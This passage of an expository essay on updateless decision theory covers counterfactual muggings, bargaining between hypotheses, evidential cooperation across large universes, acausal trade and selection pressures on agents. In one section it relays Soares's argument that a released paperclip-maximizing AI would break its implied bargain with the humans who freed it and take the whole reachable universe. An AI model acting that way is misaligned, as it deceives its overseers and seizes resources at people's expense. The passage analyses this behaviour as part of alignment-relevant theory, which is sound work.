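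The method also helps when the agent is cleverer than its predictor. In a version of the two-box problem where the boxes are closed, the agent has enough computing power to work out whether the predictor put $1 million in the second box. If it does this before deciding, it will take both boxes whatever it finds, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves the second box empty. But the predictor can follow the reasoning of the short early stage, and if that stage chooses to leave the $1,000, the predictor fills the second box.

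Demski called his own method "a dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how to choose f. One reader suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the agent should use the early stage's beliefs, but that requires a way to choose the length of the even earlier stage. Demski replied that he would prefer a method that matches people's intuitions about which facts to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction are serious. An AI that is too updateless may give up control to beings its makers don't think exist, and one that is too updateful may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents.

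Demski thinks no choice of f works in one problem. A troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as an experiment, so crossing deliberately is safe. Experiments here are random deviations that the agent makes to keep learning. According to a proof that Demski sketched but had not checked in detail, an agent whose early stage keeps growing will eventually find an argument that crossing would be a disaster. From then on it crosses only in experiments, and the troll blows up the bridge. A slower-growing f only delays this.

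Martín Soto has proposed a version in which the early stage keeps learning. A small part of the agent recommends policies for a larger part to follow far into the future, and the small part learns much more slowly than the large one. If the small part recommends paying Omega, the large part pays for a long time. Eventually the small part may change its recommendation, and the large part would then stop paying. The agent would lose the prize for all later weeks, as it would under Eventual Learning, though no formula determines when this happens.

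Soto considers this a better picture of real agents than UDT. People act on heuristics, and some are updateless in a limited way, such as the urge to punish a wrongdoer even when punishment no longer does any good. He believes that any problem this method leaves unsolved has no solution, because an agent can't have the advantages of both updating and not updating.

A commenter answered that an agent can have the knowledge as long as it first chooses a policy without looking at what the predictor did, then immediately applies that policy to what it knows. The delay is meant to keep the agent's reasoning simple enough for others to follow. This works for the boxes, where the agent that leaves $1,000 behind collects $1 million. In the weekly mugging, the agent loses $100 each week regardless of the order in which it thinks.

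### Treating calculations differently from observations

In a discussion with Soto, one commenter proposed that an agent update on everything it calculates and on nothing it observes. The reviewer of Demski's essay takes a similar position, wanting agents to keep their prior about physics and learn about logic in the ordinary way. Such an agent pays when a mugging depends on a coin flip, whether it happens once or every week, and refuses when it depends on a digit of π that the agent has worked out. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, but it would lose the prizes in muggings on mathematical facts. The commenter was willing to accept that loss because such muggings are probably rare and an agent that saw one coming could build another agent to pay in its place.

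That last claim is too strong. In Nesov's version of the digit mugging, Omega alters its copy of the agent so that the copy's calculation comes out even. An agent that has not yet calculated the digit expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. It also knows that it will refuse to pay if it finds the digit is even, so by its present beliefs it would do better not to calculate the digit.

Soto doubted that anyone can draw the line sharply. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clean boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. The commenter replied that an agent's design can supply the boundary, since whatever it computes internally is a calculation and whatever comes in through its sensors is an observation. This makes the rule definite, but the line then depends on how the agent is built rather than on the subject matter. Someone who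 works out a digit in her head will refuse to pay Omega, but she may pay if she reads the same digit in a printed table instead.

Soto was more worried about other agents. Even if everyone drew the line in the same place, some might choose not to update on their calculations because they expected to profit. In a negotiation, an agent that fixes its demands before working out what the other side will do can gain at the expense of one that always works this out first. Building a second agent to make commitments doesn't solve this problem, because the first agent has to design the second before thinking much about anything. The commenter asked for a realistic case in which it pays to be updateless about logic, having so far seen only cases where it led to terrible decisions.

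### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that the branches of a prior might bargain with each other. Ordinary UDT adds up utilities across branches, so a large enough gain in one can justify any loss in another. In Nash bargaining, a standard model of agreement, the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. Each party's gain is how much better it does than it would if they failed to agree. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero.

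In a footnote, Demski gives the example of an agent that has $500 and that Omega will visit five times about a single coin toss. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
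| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The bargaining agent pays twice and then refuses. An ordinary updateless agent that values every dollar equally pays all five times, because this gives it an average wealth of $25,250, compared with $10,400 if it pays only twice. If Omega kept coming back, the bargaining agent would stop after spending about half its money, however much it started with. In a single mugging, it pays as long as it has more than about $101.

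The example depends on what each branch has if they fail to agree. Demski sets this at $0, but an agent that refuses on tails still has its $500. Any payment therefore leaves the tails branch worse off than refusing, so it has no reason to agree. Demski recognizes that the heads branch has nothing to offer in return, and he asks the reader to imagine that the payments are part of some larger bargain between hypotheses. Nobody has yet said what else that bargain would contain.

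The agent can also reach this result without bargaining, because maximizing the product of two equally likely amounts is the same as maximizing the average of their logarithms. An ordinary updateless agent would also pay twice and stop if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth, so that each extra dollar mattered less than the one before. Demski excludes such agents from the weekly mugging by assuming that every dollar is worth as much as the last.

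Bargaining matters more when the hypotheses differ in what they value. With the nosy puppy and rainbow hypotheses, always making rainbows gives a product of 200 × 0 = 0, while looking first gives 100 × 90 = 9,000. Some other even divisions between puppies and rainbows give the same product, but looking first gives the highest if each hypothesis values its own world even slightly more than the other. Demski lists as an open problem whether similar reasoning could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World. He hopes it could, because a hypothesis that makes demands on so many other worlds is greedy and a fair prior would give it little.

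*Coherent care* sketches how the approach of *Geometric UDT* might generalize. The agent sorts possible worlds into groups by what it might turn out to care about. It must choose a policy that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. If all the worlds are in one group, the result is ordinary UDT. If the groups are fine enough, the agent can be completely updateful. The agent learns nothing about what to value from a coin toss, so heads and tails would normally belong to the same group and the agent would pay Omega every week. But it could still find out whether people want puppies and act on the answer.

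### Limits on how strongly worlds are linked

Lizard World affects an updateless agent's choices because the agent's prior makes so much there depend on what the agent does on Earth. A designer could keep UDT and rule out such priors. Demski compares this to a common assumption in the study of learning. If a single wrong move could ruin an agent forever, exploring may never be rational, so theorists assume that no such traps exist, although nobody believes this of the real world. They could similarly assume that no branch keeps depending on another forever, which would exclude the weekly mugging on a single coin. Demski's critic replies that unless dependence between branches is limited this way in reality, this amounts to advising people to be delusional.

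Diffractor's sequence *UDT1.01* measures these links. The influence of situation A on situation B is how much changing the agent's action in A changes the probability of what it observes next in B. If the change raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.53, the influence is 0.03. The definition assumes that the influence doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere.

This gives a rough test of whether an agent will outgrow its early commitments. In any situation, the agent can compare the prior probability of being there with the influence its action there has on the start of its life. If the probability is much larger, the agent chooses mostly by the action's ordinary consequences. If the influence is larger, it chooses mainly by how the action affects the start. In a world that rewards one exact policy and severely punishes any departure, the influence is high everywhere, so an agent that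 takes the possibility of such a world seriously never outgrows its early commitments.

Diffractor finds that such influence is limited in environments where every policy leads to valid probabilities. If a thousand separate choices could each add 0.03 to the probability of some observation, a policy that made all of them would push the probability above 1. So the total influence on any one situation can't be very large. An agent in such an environment should expect to defer to its earliest self at most about once, though it might keep deferring forever in histories that it thought very improbable.

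This limit would let the weekly payments continue forever. What Omega pays in any heads week depends on a single decision, the one the agent makes in the corresponding tails week, so no situation is under too much influence. To rule out endless payments, the designer would have to limit the total dependence of one branch on another, as Demski suggests.

Even where the limit holds, an agent can't always choose its actions one at a time. Diffractor's example is an agent that may take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the chance that the monster is prepared equals the agent's own probability p of fighting. The expected score is

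0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4. Whether a little more fighting is worthwhile depends on how often the agent already fights.

The decision rule Diffractor arrives at uses different past selves' beliefs to evaluate different effects of an action. For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on other branches, *UDT1.01* has it use the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. It uses that self because an earlier one would have preferred to wait for more information, and a later one would consider the matter already settled. In the mugging, the agent therefore uses the beliefs it held just before the toss, which reflect everything it has learned except the result of the toss.

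The agent therefore pays Omega, and with a single coin it keeps paying every week. But if the ordinary consequences turn out to matter far more than the past self expected, they can outweigh the commitment. For example, an agent that would be evicted without the $100 could refuse to pay Omega that week.

Diffractor reports a proof that, whatever an agent does now and in any situation, giving a little weight to UDT1.01 helps at least as much as giving the same weight to any other rule. But repeated small improvements may not lead to the best policy overall, and Diffractor describes the assumptions behind the result as "concerningly strong". UDT1.01 also doesn't yet work when it draws its beliefs directly from a logical inductor.

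### Soto's objection and Demski's reply

In an exchange under Demski's essay, Soto argued that no general rule can give an agent the benefits of both learning and updatelessness. If the agent updates on a fact, someone may have arranged to exploit agents that update on it. If it doesn't, it may be stuck forever with a mistake that the fact would have corrected. An agent can't tell in advance, for every possible environment, which updates are safe. Soto would rather people studied the priors that humans actually have and the dangers they are likely to meet, even if that work is messier than proving theorems.

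Demski replied that an agent facing the same offer many times can accept it some of the time, and so get part of the benefit of being updateless without giving up too much in any one branch. Soto did not deny this, but he thought it was a misleading way to describe the choice, because the agent must still either use the fact or not in each decision. Dividing a hundred decisions between the two options leaves each one as hard as before. Demski thought the two views were compatible.

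Soto's description fits the weekly mugging on one coin better. Each payment adds $4,950 to the policy's value under the prior but costs an agent that has seen tails $100. Stopping after nine weeks gives some of each result, but no delay makes the agent better off by both standards. With fresh coins, however, an agent can learn from every earlier toss without giving up any of Omega's prizes, because those tosses are shared evidence. Soto's general point still holds, because an agent may not know which evidence is shared. For example, another predictor could have tied a reward to how the agent would have acted if last week's toss had come out differently.

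Demski also argues that an agent should learn which prior to use. His critic had agreed that an AI should find out which of two candidate priors people actually have. Demski answers that people don't know exactly what their prior is either, so by the same reasoning they should keep learning what it ought to be. He adds that the question is which prior they would endorse, not just which one they have.

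This question may puzzle someone who regards probabilities as purely subjective, so that "50%" describes only what a person doesn't know about how the coin lands. But anyone who calls Omega's coin fair already assumes that 1/2 is the right probability to use. Demski suggests in a footnote that a coin is fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no further pattern the agent could exploit. By this standard, a single tails is no reason to abandon 1/2. An agent that learned only which prior to endorse could drop the lizards and still pay on the same coin every week.

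Soto saw no reason to think that this kind of learning is safer than other kinds. A predictor could also punish an agent for updating on which beliefs it comes to endorse, since that is another fact about the world. Demski was comfortable assuming that no predictor does this, in order to get clean theorems, as long as the resulting agent still behaves fairly sensibly if one does.

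## What does concern for acausally linked agents cost?

An agent that pays Omega on tails gives up $100 for a world that its evidence has ruled out. Updateless agents may also make sacrifices for agents that exist but that they can never reach or hear from, such as a copy playing the other side of a prisoner's dilemma. People disagree about how much an updateless agent gives up for these others and whether it can expect enough in return, but not about whether they exist.

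### How one choice is evidence about another

An EDT agent cooperates with its exact copy because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply without communicating. Each can cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Each gets $38 (19 × $2) if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. But whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating.

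The players needn't be exact copies. Suppose they think alike, so that a player who cooperates should raise her probability that each other player cooperates by Δ. Cooperating costs her $5 and brings an expected gain of 19 × Δ × $2. Under EDT, she should cooperate if Δ is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13.

This link depends on her reasons. If she cooperates because she accepts the argument from similar reasoning, she learns nothing about players who reject it. She also can't gain by adopting the rule "everyone cooperates except me". Any player could adopt the same rule with themselves as the exception, so her defection is evidence that the others are defecting too.

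Critics of EDT say that counting correlations leads to foolish choices. Suppose a gene makes people both chew gum and develop throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Someone who gave up gum because chewers tend to have the gene would only harm herself. Oesterheld replies that a shared gene is different from shared reasoning. Some decision theories count only shared reasoning, so their followers cooperate and still chew gum. Even EDT may recommend chewing, because if the gene works by creating a craving, someone who decides by thinking about the medical evidence learns nothing more about her genes from her decision.

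### Cooperation across a large universe

People on Earth usually differ too much, and know too much about one another, for one person's choice to be strong evidence about another's. Oesterheld therefore applies the argument to the universe as a whole. Several physical theories imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, or that there are many universes. If so, there are probably many other agents, some of whom think about problems like this one much as we do.

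An agent that cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which it values at 1, or build a happy and inventive society that agents elsewhere, with other values, would rate at 100. Far away, another agent cares mostly about art and has nearly run out of interesting art to make, while creatures around it suffer in ways it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can treat its own generosity as evidence of the other's, and both gain by being generous. For this to work, they must care about places they will never see and have some idea of what the other wants.

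An agent doesn't have to help the same agents that help it. Suppose six people sit in a circle, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the person on the left. If they reason alike and all give, each ends up with $5, although nobody has given anything to the person who gave to them.

Most distant agents will resemble us only slightly, but Oesterheld thinks their numbers make up for this. Even if 99.99% of them have no link to our decision, a billion others may. If our cooperating makes each of that billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

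Oesterheld doubts that generosity here would often make some distant agents less generous, because learning that one agent cooperates would normally raise our estimate of how many do. Agents also cannot all be opposites of one another. If A always does the reverse of B, and B always does the reverse of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of what it values. Let N be the number of linked agents, Δ the rise in each one's chance of helping, and b the benefit to the agent from each one that helps. The sacrifice is worth making if

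N × Δ × b > 1.

With N = 1,000, Δ = 0.01 and b = 0.2, the agent can expect ten more helpers, who bring it 2 units in total, for a net gain of 1 unit. If Δ is ten times smaller, it can expect only one more helper, who brings it 0.2 units, for a net loss of 0.8. The agent breaks even at Δ = 0.005. Nobody knows how to measure Δ, and Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple general account of how different agents' decisions correlate, so a tenfold error is easy to make.

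If the links are largely independent, the agent will probably get close to the expected number of helpers. Oesterheld compares this to drawing from a box of a million balls, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. The gamble is much riskier if the agent influences either everyone or no one. With a 1% chance of gaining all 1,000 helpers, the expected return is still 2, but the agent gets nothing 99% of the time.

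A larger universe raises N, but it may also lower b. Oesterheld considers n perfectly linked agents, each of which can either gain u for itself or give v to each of k others picked at random. If they all give, each agent has a k/n chance of receiving v from any particular giver. Its expected gain is n × (k/n) × v = kv, so giving is better if kv is greater than u. The number of agents cancels out because each additional agent is both a giver and a potential recipient.

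Having more agents does help when many of them share the same few value systems, but an agent then also gives up more by helping the other value systems. Suppose there are ten equally common value systems, and each agent can either spend 1 unit on its own or give 0.3 units to each of the ten. An agent that keeps its unit has evidence that linked agents with the same values are keeping theirs, which also benefits it. Whether giving is better depends on how strongly the agent is linked to those who share its values and to those who don't.

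| Linked agents with the same values | Linked agents with other values | Δ for same values | Δ for other values | Return from keeping | Return from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 101 | 300.3 |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 101 | 57.3 |

A large population can therefore make up for links that are weak everywhere, but not for links that are much weaker to agents with different values. However large the population in this example, sharing is worthwhile only if those links are at least about a quarter as strong as the links to agents with the same values.

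### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes this comparison more general. Each of n agents lives in its own universe and has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. An agent knows its own type t and assigns a probability P(s | t) to any other agent's being of type s. Treutlein assumes that each agent's contribution to a value system can simply be added to the others'. This suits someone who wants as much happiness as possible in total, but not someone who cares about average happiness. The expected utility of a type-t agent is then

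u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ_s P(s | t) × u(s, t),

where u(s, t) is what an agent of type s does for the values of type t. When n is large, what the agent does for itself in its own universe hardly matters. With two types, a compromise is worthwhile for an agent if

P(other type) × gain from that type's help > P(own type) × loss from its own type's giving.

If the agent thinks that a quarter of the others are of the other type, each agent of that type must provide at least three times what each agent of its own type gives up. The agent can also adjust its probabilities for doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough to count.

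The agents must still agree on a compromise without talking to each other. Treutlein shows that they can't all do as well as possible unless they maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. One way to choose the weights is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, but this can leave some agents worse off than if there were no compromise. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains, as a natural choice for like-minded agents.

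In one example, two types of agent have equal resources, and the value of resources grows with their square root. The more each type doubts that the other is common, the less it gives away and the less it gains. The figures for the symmetric case follow.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Share of resources given away | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
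| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease". As the probability falls, each agent gives less to the other type, and there are fewer agents of that type to give back. The gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns, where the first resources spent on a value system do even more good relative to later ones.

Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to say when agents could stand by such a compromise. This is a joint set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is the best one for it, given what that action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, whereas in an ordinary equilibrium each player treats the other's action as fixed and defects. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium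 is also a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore possible, but so many outcomes qualify that an agent can't tell from this which one to expect.

A group of agents might also do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution sometimes gives a group reason to do this. If outsiders respond by choosing, from the options that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group, there is always some compromise that no group would leave. If outsiders instead go back to pursuing only their own values, there may be no such compromise.

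### Transfers and specialized universes

An agent that helps distant others may give resources away, leave alone something it could have taken, and spend computing power on working out what others want. The break-even rule has to count all three. If an agent gets back 2 units for every unit it gives away but has spent 50 units on computing, it must give away more than 50 units to come out ahead.

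An agent that transfers resources to benefit acausally linked agents gives up whatever those resources would have brought it in their best use in its own world. This loss looks small in Oesterheld's example, where the agent gives up 1 unit and others gain 100. But he also concludes that an agent in a symmetric position should give its own values no more weight than those of the agents it is linked to, so it may give away most of its resources.

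*Universes can specialize* gives a reason to expect transfers this large. Universes with different physical laws may be good at producing very different things. Suppose a unit of resources makes 1 widget or 100 diamonds in one universe, and 100 widgets or 1 diamond in another. If people in the first universe want widgets and people in the second want diamonds, each group could make what the other wants, and both would get a hundred times as much. The people who want widgets would then make none themselves. With a single partner, this is still worthwhile if making diamonds raises the chance that the other universe makes widgets by more than one percentage point, though they get no widgets if the other universe doesn't make them.

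A commenter objected that nobody can ship diamonds between universes, so the division of labour does the buyers no good. The essay replies that the division of labour benefits only people who care about what exists in other universes. It also warns that the comparison to a market can mislead. If everyone maximizes one combined utility function, there may be little left to trade. And when many civilizations can supply something using few resources, competition drives the reward for supplying it down to the value of the resources used.

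Compromise can reduce how much agents give up for each other's values. Emery Cooper, whose reaction the essay reports, expects that many value systems will want groups of complex minds and will be partly compatible. A society that satisfies several of them takes fewer resources from each than a separate society would. Treutlein's figures also imply small transfers when agents doubt that others with different values are common.

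### Giving up the best response

Agents may also pass up gains without giving anything away. Oesterheld imagines a civilization that meets a much weaker one. The stronger civilization's advisers recommend destroying the weaker one and using its resources, since it could never take revenge. If the stronger civilization spares the weaker one, it transfers nothing, but it forgoes its best response to the situation.

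Oesterheld thinks that sparing weaker neighbours can be worthwhile. Most civilizations don't know how strong they are compared with the rest, so a civilization that spares weaker ones has evidence that stronger ones elsewhere will do the same. Nate Soares, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Fallenstein, thinks that sparing them can mean giving up far too much. His example is an AI that wants only paperclips and would have to leave half of the reachable universe to humans. He doubts that all the other civilizations together would offer it enough to make up for that.

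### Modelling other agents

The cooperation Oesterheld describes requires little calculation. An agent needs some idea of what others value, and he thinks ordinary intuitions about fairness may capture many of the gains. An agent needs more calculation if it wants to check whether a particular partner is keeping its side of a deal. Treutlein distinguishes cooperation based on similarity from trade in which agents simulate each other, and thinks only superhuman AI is likely to be able to run the simulations.

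Wei Dai doubts that even simulation would work well. In a comment on Tom Davidson's essay *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Dai wrote that there are too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all. Each could only take a sample and use the sample's overall statistics to decide what to trade. A civilization could then benefit without contributing, because most of the civilizations that help it would never have examined it individually. If enough civilizations reasoned this way, trade might collapse.

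Davidson replied that if every civilization simulates a million others, each appears in a million simulations on average, however many civilizations there are. Each could reward only the civilizations it sees rewarding others, so one that gave nothing would lose the rewards of every civilization that had simulated it. He thought this arrangement would be stable once it existed, but he wasn't sure civilizations could reach it. It also depends on civilizations being simulated about equally often, since one that few others simulate has less to lose by cheating.

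Free riding seems less of a threat to Oesterheld's version. He accepts that cooperators will help many agents who give nothing back, because the case for cooperating depends on the linked agents, not on how many others defect. But free riders can still reduce b. In the example with a return of 2, suppose b is 0.2 when help goes only to contributors. If helpers can't tell who contributes, and three out of four recipients don't, b falls to 0.05 and the return to 0.5.

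Davidson suggests that other people may simulate civilizations for entertainment or research, and that anyone interested in acausal trade could buy their results to reduce the modelling they have to do themselves. A commenter pointed out that people often produce information that would be useful to others without selling it.

Andrew Critch thinks simulation is the wrong method, because if A simulates B while B simulates A, the task has no obvious end. Two civilizations can instead write out arguments or proofs about each other, and results in mathematical logic show how such arguments can rely on one another without an endless regress. Critch also thinks broad norms that a great many civilizations could arrive at independently matter more than deals between pairs of them. He expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as getting others' consent before entering their territory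 or altering their minds.

If he is right, modelling takes few resources, and a single policy can earn the goodwill of many civilizations at once. A norm of this kind mainly requires the strong to leave the weak alone. It involves few transfers, so most of the loss comes from forgoing best responses.

Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms instead of working out what each one values and merging their values into a single utility function. Critch answered that merging also raises questions about boundaries. The parties have to choose between adding and multiplying their utilities, and they need protection against anyone who has exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. This explains why a merger would need rules, but it doesn't show that distant civilizations would arrive at the same rules, or that the rules would be familiar human ones.

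### What updatelessness adds

An updateful agent that follows EDT can cooperate with distant strangers, but only while it knows little enough about what they will do. Suppose a reliable informant tells each of Hofstadter's twenty players what the others are likely to do. A player's own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so Δ falls nearly to zero and she defects. The others have heard similar reports and defect too. Updateless players still cooperate, because cooperating whatever the informant says looked like the best policy before anyone heard the report.

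Learning one's own position can have the same effect. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, people stand in a line, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Suppose there are 100 people and none knows her place. Each has a 99% chance of standing behind somebody, so if they all reason alike, each can expect $4.95 from giving and $2 from keeping.

If everyone is now told their place and updates on it, the first person has nobody ahead of her to give her anything, so she keeps the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, and so on down the line. Updateless agents all still give, including the first person, who ends up $2 poorer than if she had kept her money because she acts for the sake of the 99 other positions she might have occupied.

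A powerful civilization might spare a weaker one in the hope that stronger civilizations will spare it in turn. If it discovers that it is the strongest, no one can return the favour, and an updateful agent has no further reason to hold back. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might even hide from each other to avoid learning how they rank.

The terms of a compromise can also look unfair once the agents know more. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each receive two buttons and can press only one. One button delivers cake to the agent who presses it, and the other delivers 20% more cake to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavour, and we can suppose each is equally likely. If a portion of the less-liked flavour is worth 1, agent 1 can expect the following.

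| Plan | Value to agent 1 if strawberry | Value to agent 1 if vanilla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both send cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All the cake goes to whoever likes it more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the last plan. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing from it, but an updateless agent 1 still sends its cake away. Treutlein avoids this problem by assuming that agents commit to a compromise and don't revise it as they learn more about their situation.

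How much an agent gives up for others may depend on how much of its knowledge it sets aside. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong excludes from his simplest model any deal made before an agent exists, so an agent has no obligation to serve values it could have had but doesn't. He says that dropping this assumption could change acausal trade radically, perhaps turning it into the pursuit of a single utility function taken from the prior. An agent that sets aside even the knowledge that it exists may therefore have to serve values that no existing agent holds. It would then be making sacrifices for worlds that aren't actual, as well as for actual strangers.

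*Universes can specialize* mentions more moderate deals that agents might have accepted before they knew who they were, such as agreeing that those who turn out to be powerful will give up some of their power. An agent that already expects to be powerful has less reason to accept such a deal, so the cost depends heavily on how much information its prior contained.

### Why such agents need not be generous

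Soares argues that agents of this kind would not be kind to everyone. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent leaves the $1,000 because the predictor's action depends on the agent's choice. If somebody fills the boxes without predicting anything, the same agent takes both. Likewise, it cooperates with a copy of itself because that gets it more of what it wants, and it defects against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it.

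He applies this to the AI that wants only paperclips. Suppose humans have it locked up and it can't trick or hack its way out, a situation he considers very unlikely. They can't fully understand how it thinks, but they guess there is a 50% chance that it will leave them half of the reachable universe if they let it out. On average this gives them a quarter, which may be more than they expect from the next AI, so they release it.

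Once free, the AI can ask whether the humans would have kept it locked up if it had planned to take everything. They wouldn't have, because they couldn't tell an AI that would pay from one that would cheat them. Its decision to pay has no effect on whether they release it, so Δ is zero and it keeps the whole universe. To strike a real bargain, humans would have to understand the AI's reasoning well enough to release it only if it was going to pay. Soares thinks people who could do this could probably build an AI that wanted to help them in the first place.

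Giving humans one star system would take only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within the AI's reach. If release is worth all of those resources to the AI, the gift would be worthwhile even if the chance that the humans' decision had depended on it were only slightly above one in 10²⁴. Soares expects a superintelligent AI to be able to rule out even that chance by studying the people who released it and confirming that they had never examined the relevant part of its reasoning.

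The AI could have a different reason to give something up, since in Oesterheld's account the agent it helps doesn't have to be the one that reciprocates. Soares accepts that an agent should cooperate even with the painted rock if most of the others it might meet would cooperate only with agents that do. He doesn't think that the universe is like that. He also doesn't think that enough distant civilizations would offer paperclips in return for mercy towards humans, because those that wanted more flourishing societies could create them with fewer resources in places that already had friendly AIs.

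Oesterheld and Soares agree that an agent should give up resources only for what it can expect in return, but they expect very different returns. A paperclip AI with enough linked agents in other universes could have reason to make fewer paperclips and use the resources for whatever those agents valued. Humans would benefit only if enough of those agents wanted humans to do well.

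## Does competition remove agents that pay these costs?

An agent that pays $100 on tails gets nothing for it in the world where it lives, and helping a distant stranger's values brings in no resources that it can reinvest. A rival that keeps these resources can use them to grow. If the two compete for land or customers, agents that give up resources for other worlds should become rare, however good their reasons.

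Even small costs have this effect if they recur. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and invest it equally well, but one gives away 1% of its wealth each year. After t years it has 0.99^t times as much as its rival, which is about 37% after 100 years and about 0.004% after 1,000. If it gives away only 0.01% a year, the same decline takes about 100 times as long, reaching 37% after about 10,000 years.

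The loss from a single gift doesn't compound in this way. An agent that gives away 1% of its wealth once, and then grows as fast as its rival, still has 99% of the rival's wealth 1,000 years later. The argument also assumes that the payer gains nothing in its own world from being the kind of agent that pays. If its reputation or character added 1.01% to its wealth each year, that would cancel a yearly cost of 1%.

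### Separate tosses and shared tosses

Agents who pay Omega can gain or lose ground to those who refuse, depending on whether the payers share a coin toss. Suppose Omega visits 1,000 payers every week and tosses a separate coin for each. About half of them win $10,000 and the rest lose $100, for an average gain of $4,950 each. They receive this money in the actual world, so it helps them outgrow the refusers. But if a single toss settles every visit to every payer, and it lands tails, they all lose $100 a week for as long as the visits continue.

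| Omega's coin | Weekly result for each payer | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|
| A separate toss for each agent every week | $4,950 on average | Payers |
| One toss every week for everybody | $10,000 after heads, −$100 after tails | Payers, once heads comes up often enough |
| One toss for all time, landing heads | $10,000 | Payers |
| One toss for all time, landing tails | −$100 | Refusers |

Evolutionary economists similarly distinguish individual risks, such as meeting a snake, which affect each member of a population separately, from shared risks, such as a harsh winter, which affect all members at once. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) finds that selection favours types that are less averse to individual risk than to shared risk.

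Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* gives an extreme example in which, each year, a whole population either doubles or dies out. If the chances are equal, its expected size never changes, but it actually keeps doubling until the year it disappears. If each animal took the same gamble separately, about half would leave two descendants and half none, and a large population would stay roughly the same size.

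The difference can decide whether payers survive when the prize is small. Take the mugging with a $101 prize, and suppose that the payment is a tenth of what an agent has. If resources turn into descendants, a payer leaves 1.101 descendants after heads and 0.9 after tails, and a refuser always leaves one. With separate tosses, a large population of payers grows by a factor of 1.0005 each generation. With one toss per generation for everybody, a heads and a tails together multiply the population by

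1.101 × 0.9 = 0.9909.

After 1,000 generations, payers with separate tosses have increased by about 65%. Payers who share each toss have fallen to about 1% of their original number, assuming equal numbers of heads and tails. An updateless agent that values every descendant equally would pay in both cases, because the expected number of descendants after one toss is the same. With Omega's usual prize, a winning toss multiplies the number of payers by 11 and a losing toss multiplies it by 0.9, so payers increase even if they share every toss.

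Heller and Nehama describe the utility function that produces the fastest long-run growth. It is linear for individual risks and logarithmic for shared ones, so an agent with it would accept the $101 mugging if a separate coin were flipped for each agent, but refuse if one coin were flipped for all of them. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* also separates shared risks that alter birth and death rates from disasters that reduce a population all at once, and gives each its own term in the utility function.

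Robson also shows that selection can favour a gamble with lower payoffs whether it wins or loses. Suppose each member of another type tosses its own coin for 1.1 or 0.899 descendants, while payers share one toss each generation for 1.101 or 0.9. The other type's population shrinks by 0.05% a generation, and the payers' shrinks by about 0.46%.

If Omega tosses one coin for all time and it lands tails, payers dwindle, although the same policy would have made them rich had it landed heads. Payers do better than refusers if we count survivors in both worlds, weighted by the prior, but worse if we count only survivors in the tails world. Selection can't show which count matters, because that is the question payers and refusers disagree about. But people in the tails world can still expect to meet fewer payers as time passes.

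### Selection acts on policies

Natural selection favours organisms according to how well their whole way of responding to the world works, rather than how well they make any single decision. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, Okasha uses this to ask whether evolution would produce creatures that update their beliefs.

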